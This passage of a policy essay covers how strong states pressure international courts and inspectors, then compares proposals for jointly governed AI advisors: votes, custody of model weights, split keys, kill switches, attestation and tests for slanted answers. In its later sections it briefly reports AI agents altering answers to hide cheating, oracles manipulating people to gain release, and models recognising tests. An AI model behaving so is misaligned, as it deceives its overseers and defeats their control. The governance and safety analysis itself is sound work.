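So far the cases have continued. In October 2025 the Court convicted a Sudanese militia commander, its first conviction in a case referred by the Security Council. It has also set the trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, to start on 30 November 2026. Three judges are suing the American government over the sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

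The Court has much less success with arrests, which it depends on governments to make. At least 32 warrants remain outstanding, and in March 2026 judges found that a member state had failed to arrest Putin while he was on its territory. Six states gave notice during the last reporting year that they would leave, although Hungary has reversed its decision.

In July 2026 the members also dismissed Khan, by 82 votes out of 125, over alleged sexual misconduct with a subordinate. He denied the allegations, according to Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026). The National's *Karim Khan dismissed as ICC prosecutor* (2026) reports that his defenders portrayed the vote as politicized by the Trump administration. The complaint is enough to explain the dismissal, and the majority was well above the 63 votes required. But the rules make a prosecutor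 easier to remove than a judge, whose removal requires a two-thirds vote of the members after two-thirds of the other judges have recommended it.

### The Iraq inspections

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. The United States wanted them to confirm that Iraq was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, a finding that would have justified an invasion.

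An earlier UN inspection team had lost much of its credibility. Its inspectors were on loan from governments, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the team to eavesdrop on Iraq's leadership. That year the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, which employed its inspectors as UN staff and was funded by Iraqi oil sales. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, ran the commission, while ElBaradei's IAEA handled the nuclear inspections.

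The American case on nuclear weapons relied heavily on two claims: that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges and that it had sought uranium from Niger. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Council that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the documents on Niger were not authentic. He said inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in three months of work.

Blix was more cautious. His inspectors had found no stocks of banned chemical or biological weapons, but Iraq had not accounted for anthrax and nerve agent it once had. In January he had told the Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and the American government quoted him approvingly. In March he reported better cooperation and asked for more months of inspections. About ten days later the United States advised the inspectors to leave, and the invasion began on 20 March.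 American investigators then searched Iraq for more than a year, found no stockpiles, and concluded that its nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

The findings probably helped to keep the Council from approving the war, though they did not prevent the war itself. The United States, Britain and Spain withdrew a draft resolution because France was threatening a veto and they did not have the nine votes they needed anyway. Chile and Mexico, both temporary members, had wanted to give the inspectors more time.

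### Bending, disabling and ignoring

A state that dislikes an independent body can try to influence its officials so that they reach a different conclusion. It can also try to disable the body, as the United States did to the Appellate Body and is threatening to do to the ICC, or it can ignore the body's findings, as the United States did in Iraq.

Only bending is capture, because only then does the organization itself make a decision that violates its standards. It also deceives other states the most. When the United States invaded Iraq, anyone could compare what ElBaradei had said with what American officials claimed. Investors who used the World Bank's altered *Doing Business* rankings had no comparable sign that something was wrong.

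In these three cases the strong state mostly got its way without changing the findings. This suggests that independence protects findings, and that strong states instead put pressure on the body's ability to work or on compliance with its decisions. But the evidence is biased, because sanctions and empty seats make news, while a judge who quietly softens a ruling to avoid them does not. Khan's decision on Afghanistan may have been this kind of concession.

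### The EU Court of Justice

The EU Court of Justice has ruled against strong members for more than sixty years, and they usually comply. In 2015 Germany passed a law to charge drivers for using its motorways while cutting taxes by the same amount for owners of cars registered in Germany, so that only foreigners would bear the charge. Austria sued, and in June 2019 the Court ruled that the scheme was discriminatory. Germany abandoned the toll, although it later paid €243 million in compensation for cancelling the contracts.

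The judges' terms are renewable and one government can block an appointment, but the judges deliberate in secret and publish a single ruling without dissents, so a government doesn't know how its nominee voted. When an appointment is blocked, the previous judge stays in office. If the WTO had used that rule, the United States could not have emptied the Appellate Body by refusing to replace its members.

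The EU Court gets much of its strength from national courts. A German judge who is unsure what EU law requires can ask the EU Court and then applies its answer in a German judgment. A government that wanted to ignore the result would have to disobey its own courts. The EU can also withhold money. In 2021 the Court fined Poland €1 million a day in a dispute over the discipline of judges, and when Poland didn't pay, the European Commission deducted the fines from its EU funding.

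The last support for the EU Court's independence is what a member would lose by leaving, which also helps the EU's voting rules hold against Germany. Britain left, and ending the Court's authority was one of its government's stated aims, but it gave up full access to its largest market. The United States faces no comparable loss when it disables the Appellate Body, because other countries still want to sell to Americans. The EU Court therefore shows that independence can last among states that depend on one another.

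Governments may have some influence even over this court. In a 2008 study of its rulings, Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla found that it sided with a government more often when other governments had filed arguments in support. They inferred that the judges feared defiance or a change in the law. Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell replied, using the same data, that governments almost never had a realistic chance of overturning a ruling. The supporting arguments may also have persuaded the judges on their merits.

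### The complaint of overreach

Governments that attack independent bodies usually accuse them of exceeding their powers. The United States has listed 56 alleged examples from the rulings of the WTO's Appellate Body between 2000 and 2019. WTO rules forbid the Appellate Body to add to members' obligations, and American officials argue that it did so, including in its rulings on zeroing.

Defenders reply that every treaty has gaps, and that judges have to decide the case in front of them even if negotiators left the question open. This is true, but it is a weaker defence at the WTO than in a national court, because a parliament that dislikes a ruling can change the law. A mistake by the Appellate Body was close to permanent, because WTO members have never used their power to adopt a binding interpretation by a three-quarters vote, and amending the rules is harder still.

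That is a good argument for a way to correct rulings, but it does not justify removing appeals altogether, which also let governments escape panel rulings that nobody considers overreach. The 132 members who want the seats filled say reform talks can continue while the Appellate Body works. The United States rejects this, and it has little reason to hurry because it already has what it gains from the block. One option under discussion is to make panel rulings final, which would stop governments from escaping them but would also abandon appeals.

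Germany's Constitutional Court made a similar complaint against the EU Court in May 2020, when it held that the EU Court had exceeded its powers in a ruling on central bank bond purchases. Both courts kept working while the European Commission began legal action against Germany and then dropped it in 2021, after the German government formally affirmed that EU law takes precedence.

The objection to the ICC is about consent. *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer* (Massoud, 2026) quotes Rubio accusing the Court of pursuing "officials whose government has not consented to ICC jurisdiction". The Court's supporters answer that any country may try a foreigner for a crime committed on its soil, and that members have passed this power to a shared court. This answer is convincing for soldiers and ordinary officials, but less so for sitting heads of government, who have traditionally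 been immune from foreign courts. Lawyers disagree about whether members can remove that immunity from the leader of a state that never joined.

Members could therefore have good legal reasons to narrow the Court's reach on this one point. But if they do so before April, they will be acting under a threat to close the Court, and other powerful states will have reason to try the same method.

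## Votes and custody in proposals for jointly governed AI

A shared advisor is a superhuman question-answering AI that several states own and govern together. A finance minister could ask it how to stop a run on the currency, and a diplomat could ask which clause of a draft treaty will cause trouble in ten years. It would only give answers, and people would decide what to do with them. But a government that got better answers than its rivals would have a large advantage in trade talks, espionage and war.

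Nobody has built a jointly governed AI advisor yet. In late 2026, private companies own the strongest AI models, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

To control an AI advisor, a state needs both votes and custody. Custody is physical and technical control of the machines and model files on which the AI runs. The files contain the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A state with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the AI without anyone's permission. None of the main proposals for governing AI jointly deals only with an advisor, but two include rules on both votes and custody that could apply to one.

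### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

The most detailed proposal for jointly governed AI is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It proposes that a group of democracies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would follow the example of Intelsat, the satellite organization in which the United States began with 61 percent of the votes. As Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains, other countries would get real influence over a few decisions, and the United States would run the project day to day. Forethought does not plan to develop the idea further and expects many of the details to be wrong.

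The project would have nine founders. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Votes follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
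| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later members and companies | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. Such countries would share the 10 percent, half of it equally and half by population, even if they never joined. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members' shares carry no votes. But its voting rule ties votes to equity and makes an exception only for companies.

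Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include which company develops the AI, when to deploy a model and what limits to put on its values. One such limit would prevent the AI from being loyal to a single country or person.

The United States can block any major decision, because everyone else together has at most 48 percent of the votes. To pass one, it needs another 14.7 percentage points, or about 31 percent of the votes that others hold. Under Intelsat's interim rules, the United States usually needed 12.5 of the other members' 39 votes, or 32 percent. The founders' count is the main addition to the Intelsat formula.

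The nine founders together have 67 percent of the votes, a third of a point more than they need to pass a decision. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each would have about 1.9 percent, and if any one of them withheld its votes, the rest would have 65.1 percent. If the threshold is two-thirds of all equity, each of the eight would therefore have a veto until other countries also had votes. After that, four founders would be needed to block a decision. The four chip-making countries could do so together, while the United States and its Five Eyes partners would be one founder short of the six needed to pass a decision.

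### When companies buy the shares

Companies can buy part of the 23 percent but cannot vote. The result depends on whether their shares still count towards the total. If only shares with votes count, the American share rises as companies buy more:

| Who buys the 23 percent | Do the reserved shares vote? | US share of votes | Share of the eight other founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52% | 15% |
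| Countries | No | 57.8% | 16.7% |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 19.5% |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | 22.4% |

In the third row, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. It passes two-thirds only if companies buy more than 22 of the 23 points on offer, or at least 12 if the reserved shares carry no votes. The project would sell the 23 points in stages to pay for successive training runs, and before the first sale the vote totals would be the same as if companies had bought everything. The United States could therefore also start out above two-thirds.

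If companies' shares count towards the total, they work like permanent abstentions. If companies held the whole 23 percent, at most 77 percent could support a decision that needs 66.7 percent, and the eight smaller founders could block it with their 15 percent. Depending on whether companies' shares count, the same sale of shares could therefore let the United States meet the voting threshold alone or make its partners much harder to outvote. A treaty would have to specify which rule applies, and Forethought's draft does not.

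Counting founders as well as votes would limit US control, since the United States would need five other founders to agree even if it held 77.6 percent of the votes. But Forethought's plain-English draft of the treaty leaves out the founders' count and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. The omission is probably an oversight, because Forethought presents the draft as a fuller version of the same proposal.

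Without the count, the eight smaller founders would lose their power to block once other countries held enough votes to supply the 14.7 points the United States lacks. China, which Forethought encourages to join as a later member, could supply those points if it bought enough shares. If the American share passed two-thirds, the United States would not need any other country's votes. The draft lists treaty amendments among the major decisions, so the United States could then lawfully rewrite all the other rules, including the promise to replace the whole arrangement within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

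### What counts as a major decision

The United States makes any decision that is not on the major list. The draft has no procedure for deciding whether a disputed matter is on the list. If that counts as an ordinary decision, the United States would make it too. The permanent members of the Security Council have a similar advantage in the "double veto".

For a shared advisor, the most important omission from the list of major decisions is access. The list includes deploying a model, but not who may question a model before its release, how much computer time each member gets or who can read the record of other members' questions. A simple majority could therefore give American officials first use of the advisor and the right to see what Germany had asked it.

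Members would also agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved and supervised the training. Approval isn't on the list of major decisions either, though "enforcement" of the project's agreements is. Unless approval counts as enforcement, the United States could approve a large training run of its own and refuse one in Japan.

The eight smaller founders can block major decisions but cannot initiate them. This helps them before a model is released, when they can refuse to deploy it if its answers seem to favour the United States. If they noticed the slant only after release, correcting it would require a new decision, which the United States could block.

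Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join at all. It thinks the most likely alternative is that the United States or its companies develop AGI without giving other countries any say. It concedes that leaving most of humanity out of the founding group is unjust. The argument for the majority is strongest for decisions that must be made quickly, such as how to repair a security flaw. It is much weaker for decisions about access to the finished system, where the members' interests conflict most and a delay of a few weeks would usually do little harm.

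### Shared switches and split files

The custody rules are meant to stop the United States from seizing the system once it works. Half of the project's computers would be on American soil and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

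Cryptographers have a standard method for splitting the key to an encrypted file, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key is a number k, hidden in a formula with five other random numbers:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six of these values are enough to work out the formula, and so the key. In practice the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that five values reveal nothing about the key.

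These rules distribute power very differently from the votes:

| Action | What it needs | United States alone | The eight other founders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | More than half the votes | Can pass or block it | Can do neither |
| Major decision, with the founders' count | Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | Can block it | Can block it, and any four are enough |
| Major decision, under the draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | Can block it, and can pass it if its share exceeds two-thirds | Can't block it if the United States finds enough votes elsewhere |
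| Decrypting the model | Six founders | Can neither do it nor prevent it | Can do it or prevent it |
| Shutting down the data centres | A kill switch | Can do it | Can do it |

The United States has a veto in every vote but is only one of nine key holders. Six of the others could decrypt the model without American consent if they had the encrypted files and enough computers to run it.

Forethought doesn't specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If one could, New Zealand could shut down an advisor whose deployment it had no power to block. That would protect small founders but also let any of them hold up the project to win something unrelated, as the United States did with the Bosnia mission in 2002. If several founders had to act together, small ones would lose this power, and the number required would matter as much as any voting threshold. The draft treaty includes neither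 the switches nor the split files, so founders who relied on them would have to negotiate those articles from scratch.

### Shares in a company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) favors having one or more companies develop AGI over creating a new international organization. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies, and the host country, probably the United States, would regulate them.

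Voting power would depend on the class of share. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share carries one vote, class B ten and class C a thousand. Anyone could buy class A. Classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and class C might go to key parties as founders' shares.

Suppose the company has 99 class A shares with one vote each and one class C share with 1,000 votes. The class C holder would have 91 percent of the votes but a claim to only 1 percent of the profits. Bostrom also suggests that each foreign country's holdings might be limited, perhaps to 20 percent. A limit on shares would do little to limit votes if some of those shares were class C. Bostrom wants both votes and profits to be widely spread, but that would depend on who got the class C shares at the start.

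The host government has a veto even without shares, because it can forbid the company to develop or sell a product it considers unsafe. Bostrom proposes that it promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Other governments could regulate the company's products in their own markets and, as a last resort, seize any of its data centres on their territory. Bostrom also mentions a mechanism that would disable important hardware remotely if a set number of parties agreed, which is a more precise version of Forethought's kill switches.

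Bostrom mainly argues that property law is older and more firmly established than any voting rule written for AGI. If influential Americans and foreigners had money in the company, they would all have a reason to oppose its seizure. Bostrom also calculates that this model would spread profits and influence more evenly than an American government project. On the Gini index, where 0 is complete equality and 1 means that one person has everything, world share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else. But that estimate assumes that influence is proportional to stock ownership, and Class C shares could easily reverse the comparison on influence.

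A more basic problem for a shared advisor is that owning part of a company does not include the right to use its products. A foreign government could hold a tenth of the votes and still have no access to the best model if the host country banned its export. Bostrom expects that the United States might impose such restrictions, and that rivals such as China might therefore continue their own projects. American law already allows the government to restrict foreign investors' voting rights on security grounds.

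### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could add other states with significant power over AI, but Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in amendments so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

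If the council's two founders have one vote each, a majority requires both, so each has a veto. This makes it much harder for either to capture the council alone, but other countries would at first have no vote on rules that applied to them. The two founders could also agree on an exception that suited them both.

The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the level at which Forethought's project would require approval. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions, locate AI chips and check how their owners used them, and the United States and China would also verify compliance independently. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could build a superhuman advisor, so the members would at most share custody of chips.

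Deadlock on the council would leave the ban's limits where they were. Scher and colleagues note that better methods let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing. A fixed limit would therefore become looser every year, and a member that wanted looser limits could get them by refusing to lower the number.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments have signed one of these agreements. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, on China's initiative. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

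The World AI Cooperation Organization is still being formed. China's legislature was the first to ratify the agreement, in a vote on 6 November. Russia's government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026).

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's planned work is modest compared with the other proposals. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as common technical standards, compatible systems and support for open-source software. Chinese officials also emphasize training and practical help for developing countries. None of this involves an AI that the members would own together, so the organization doesn't need rules on who keeps the model files.

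At the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, António Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Neither that report nor China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) explains how many votes each member has. If the 38 founders had equal votes, China would have 2.6 percent. If China had the same position as in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, it would have about ten times that share and a veto over the most important decisions. Under either rule, the headquarters would be in Shanghai, and China could influence the organization through its money and staff as well as its votes.

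## Which safeguards would hold for a shared superhuman advisor

A state that captures the IMF might get an easier loan for an ally, but one that took over a shared advisor could keep the whole system and shut the other members out. We can only infer how well an advisor's safeguards would work from research on AI and from organizations that share money, satellites or legal authority.

Four questions help test whether a safeguard would work for an advisor. Who holds the computers? Would the other members see a breach in time? Could a state gain more from one breach than from all later cooperation? Can anyone skew the advisor's answers without a vote? The table assumes that the dominant state is also the host, the country with most of the computers.

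| Safeguard | Who holds the machines? | Would others see a breach in time? | Could one breach outweigh later cooperation? | Can someone bend the answers without a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, supermajority or double majority | The host | Only if the host asks for a vote | Yes | Yes |
| Vote cap with renegotiation | The host | Perhaps at the next renegotiation | Yes | Yes |
| Independent operators | The operators, on the host's territory | Probably, if they can report it safely | Yes | Yes, by putting pressure on the operators |
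| Split custody and shutdown switches | Several members | A seizure, yes; a copy, perhaps not | Less likely, if the switches work | Yes |

Vetoes, supermajorities and double majorities do badly because they apply only to the organization's decisions, and a host could copy the model files without a vote. These rules would still matter while the host wanted the partnership to continue. A double majority, for example, could require support from both the countries that pay and those that make the chips.

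A cap on the host's votes, with a promise to renegotiate, worked at Intelsat because the United States still wanted the other members' goodwill. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) favours temporary rules for AI too, because members could later design better ones with the AI's help. But by then the host might not need the other members. It could refuse new terms, as the United States could have done at Intelsat, and it would enter the talks with most of the machines on its territory.

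### Possession of the machines

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of partners so they could look for security flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that the company alone had chosen the partners, and that many governments were asking for access. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked, "What about all the companies and all the countries that didn't get access?"

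Two months later the US government overrode the company. The Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models Anthropic had just released (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers (Day, *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI*, 2026). After two weeks the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026).

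In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating who could use the newest AI models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

No treaty entitled foreign customers to these models, so the United States did not break a promise to partners. But the order shows that a host can quickly cut off foreign users using only its legal power over a company on its territory.

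Any shared advisor would probably depend heavily on American computers. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's computing power for AI, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025).

The US government might not have to seize a data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and services and make companies accept defence contracts. A president might use it to direct chips to a national project, leaving too few for anyone else, though experts disagree about how far the law reaches.

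Independent operators would be a better safeguard than a voting board because they could refuse an order to slant the advisor or hand it over. International courts and inspectors have mostly kept their findings honest under pressure from strong states, and an advisor's answers are a kind of finding. But the operators would depend on the host state for visas, salaries and electricity, and if they refused to cooperate, the host could replace them with its own engineers. Unlike a court, which can't issue rulings without judges, the advisor could keep working after its original operators left.

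### What a breach would be worth

Economists use repeated games to study when a member keeps a promise that nobody can enforce. In the simplest version, the other members permanently stop cooperating with any member they catch breaking the rules. The numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose a member gains 10 a year from cooperation and values each next year at 0.9 of the present one. If the others exclude it, it loses

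10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 90

A member gains from a breach if it brings in more than 90 times the chance of detection. Late detection also reduces the member's loss, because it keeps the benefits of cooperation until it is caught.

| Value of the breach | Detection certain: cost 90 | Detection half likely: cost 45 | Detection certain but six years late: cost 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
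| 1,000 | Pays | Pays | Pays |

Breaches at the IMF are probably more like the first row. A soft loan for an ally is useful to the United States but not worth losing the organization over, which fits Stone's theory that the United States intervenes only occasionally. Better monitoring can prevent a breach of that size, but not one worth 1,000, which would leave the state that committed it better off even if every other member saw it at once.

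An advisor might not resemble the second row, because it would also make cooperation more valuable. If shared use were worth 200 a year instead of 10, a state excluded for a breach would lose 1,800, more than the 1,000 it gained from the breach. When detection is certain, a state gains from a breach only if the breach is worth more than nine years of cooperation.

Which safeguards would hold depends on how much more a state would gain from having the advisor to itself. In medicine the difference may be small, since a cure helps American patients just as much if Germans have it too. In espionage, war and trade talks, much of the advisor's value to a state comes from other states not having it.

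Forethought describes the extreme case in *AGI and World Government*. If the first very capable AI quickly improved itself, its owners might gain enough advantage to dominate the world. The other members could no longer punish a breach, so the owners' loss from one would fall from 90 to zero, and even the breach worth 50 would leave them better off. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on how fast AI improves and how soon others catch up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself show that a catastrophe will follow. One also has to explain why nobody could correct the situation.

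An AI that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle, might still give its owner this much power, even though people would have to carry out its plans. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of part of a book by Bostrom, notes that anyone who can build a good oracle can probably build a generally capable AI too. A host that took the model files might therefore turn the advisor into an AI that carries out plans itself.

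The game also leaves out some reasons to keep a promise. A host that betrayed its closest allies could lose military bases and trade as well as its share of the advisor. But the other members might not punish it for long. The United States has left UNESCO and come back, and members that badly wanted access to the advisor would have a strong reason to accept the host's apology.

### Noticing a breach

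Other members would know within hours if the host seized a data centre, but they might not notice if it copied the model files, because the originals would still be there and the shared advisor would keep working.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends data centres that do only AI work, since other heavy computing would make it hard to learn anything from their power use. It also recommends keeping them away from sensitive military sites, where inspections could expose secrets. Both measures would help inspectors check the project's own machines, but a host with a secret copy would probably run it at a military site that inspectors can't enter.

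Members could also check which model is answering their questions. In one method, called attestation, protected hardware produces a signed record of the software it ran. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, rates attestation as much more important in agreements between countries than within one country. A German official could compare the record with the version that members had approved and quickly spot a substitute. But the record would not show whether the approved version gives fair answers, or anything about a copy elsewhere.

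Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that keeping determined states from stealing model files may be impossible without a government's help. The government best placed to protect a shared advisor would be the host's, which is also the one most able to copy it.

Staff might be the best source of warnings. For an AI project run by the US government, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting whistleblowers and giving technical staff an anonymous channel for raising safety concerns. A shared project could extend this by letting staff report to every member government. That might not be enough, since the World Bank employees who altered the *Doing Business* data mostly kept quiet until the manager they feared had left.

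### Split keys and shutdown switches

Split custody is the best reason for optimism, because the IMF has nothing like it. Under Forethought's proposal, six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model files. If the United States seized every data centre while the files were encrypted, it still could not read them.

An AI normally can't run on encrypted files, so the founders would have to unlock the advisor to use it. A readable copy would then be in the memory of machines on the host's territory. A split key therefore protects a stored model much better than one that officials question every day.

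There are two possible ways around this. One is to use chips that keep the readable files in protected memory and erase them if anyone tampers with the hardware. Scher and colleagues note that today's AI chips have only limited security features, so engineers would have to develop these chips first. The other is to keep the model encrypted even while it runs, which the online forum post *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes. A defender of the idea concedes there that hardware flaws are a major limitation. Computing with encrypted data is also far slower than ordinary computing.

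A shutdown switch can't stop the host from taking the machines, but it can make them worthless to it. Suppose the breach is worth 1,000 if the switch fails and nothing if it works, and that the other members can punish the host only if it works. These numbers are again an illustration:

| Chance that the switch works | Expected gain from the breach | Expected cost | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
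| 50% | 500 | 45 | Yes |
| 90% | 100 | 81 | Yes |
| 95% | 50 | 85.5 | No |

The switch has to work about 92 percent of the time to deter the host. That is hard to achieve with equipment inside buildings that the host can surround with soldiers. Still, a switch that reliable could deter a breach that no threat of exclusion would prevent.

If the switch works by sending a stop signal, the host can defeat it by cutting the cable. A safer system would run only while it received regular permission from the other founders, perhaps once a day, so cutting the cable would shut it down. The host could still try to modify the chips. It could also run a copy of the advisor on machines that never had a switch, so switches are much less useful if its files can leak.

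Daily permission would also strengthen the voting rules. When members of an organization can't agree, the existing arrangement usually continues, which favours whoever hosts the machines. If the advisor needed six founders to renew its permission each day, a deadlock would shut it down and hurt the host as much as anyone else. However, any four founders could then shut down the advisor by refusing to renew, perhaps to win concessions on an unrelated issue.

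### The chip suppliers

Some likely partners also have leverage outside the project. In 1964, European governments could not credibly threaten to build their own satellites, but Forethought argues that the United States depends more on its allies for advanced AI than it did for satellites. The Netherlands, for example, could stop exporting the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought also suggests that allies could threaten to supply China instead, ban their citizens from working on American AI or start a joint programme of their own.

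These threats would be most useful before the advisor existed, when the United States still needed new chips to build it. An export ban would not affect chips already in American data centres, and a host that had just taken over a working advisor could probably run it on them for years. The allies could do more damage if the advisor quickly became outdated without new hardware.

The United States has similar leverage over its partners because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using export controls on chips to persuade countries to join an international AI agency. A host could use the same controls to keep members from complaining.

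Putting all the chip suppliers in one project would also leave fewer outside countries able to resist if the host took over. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought notes that outside countries might restrain a leading state by threatening war or withholding parts for chipmaking. That would be harder if the countries that make those parts had joined the project, even though membership would give them more influence inside it.

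### Slanted answers

None of these safeguards fully protects against an advisor that favours the host while running the approved files in the right building. The host could bias the advisor by influencing the training data before members approve the model, or by adding hidden instructions afterwards. Attestation might catch the instructions if it covered everything the model reads, but the training data would be much harder to check.

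*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) starts from the problem that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers. The paper addresses the risk that the AI will use them to manipulate people for its own ends, such as getting them to release it. A host could also use the answers to manipulate other governments.

Suppose a finance minister asks how to rescue a failing bank, and three plans would work about equally well. If the advisor always recommends the plan that repays American lenders first, its advice favours the United States even though each answer is defensible. The *Doing Business* managers did something similar when they looked for figures that were open to question. Their emails left a record of this, but the only trace of a slant inside a model might be billions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

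The members could test the advisor for a pattern of favoring the host by asking it questions with two equally good answers, one of which is better for the host. A fair advisor should choose the host's answer about half the time. Choosing it 12 times out of 20 would mean little, because a fair advisor would choose it at least that often in about a quarter of such tests. The members should be suspicious if it chose the host's answer 60 times out of 100, since a fair advisor would reach 60 or more only about 3 percent of the time. They could also ask the same question twice with the countries' names swapped.

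Such tests would probably catch a general slant but would miss one that appears only in a rare and important case, such as a question about a war the host is planning. The advisor might also recognize a test. In September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had "altered their answers to hide their cheating", according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. Those agents were cheating on tasks, not serving a government, but the same ability could make a slant harder to find.

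*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* proposes two designs that limit manipulation. In one, the oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. In the other, it can pass on only a little information, for example by choosing from a short list. An answer chosen from eight options carries at most three bits of information, which leaves little room for persuasion. Members who agreed on the list in advance could also count how often the advisor chose what the host wanted. The host could still influence the choice, and many of the most useful answers, such as a complete plan for a bank rescue, would not fit on a list.

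### How an advisor could help or hinder capture

An advisor could make other kinds of capture easier to detect. A small country's delegation can't compare a new IMF loan with hundreds of earlier ones, but an advisor could do so in minutes and flag unusually soft terms. It might also have detected that several small changes to the *Doing Business* data all raised China's score.

A separate AI could check the advisor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and suggests using it to check other AI systems. Members would have to train and run it outside the host's control, or it might share the advisor's bias. Because so much of the world's computing power is in the United States, the checker would probably be less capable than the advisor. It might still be useful because checking an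 argument is often easier than making one, though this is less true of political advice than of a mathematical proof.

The same abilities could help a dominant state win votes. Before the IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the United States and its European partners spent months negotiating over what Russia, China and other governments would accept. An advisor might predict which governments were undecided and find the smallest offer that would persuade each one. Forethought lists forecasting among the helpful abilities that a joint project should promote, but forecasting would also help a state buy votes.

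*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that prediction, persuasion and decision support can increase the influence of whoever controls an AI, even if it works as they intend. Sharing control reduces this danger but may not remove it. If the United States and Malawi both asked how to win a vote at the World Bank, they might get equally good advice, but the United States could offer other governments loans, weapons and access to its market. Malawi would gain more from the analysis, because it has far fewer experts of its own.

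If the host could read the other members' questions, it would also know what they planned to ask for in negotiations and how much they were willing to give up. If Malawi asked the advisor whether its recent answers had favoured the United States, American officials could learn of the question before Malawi had told anyone else.
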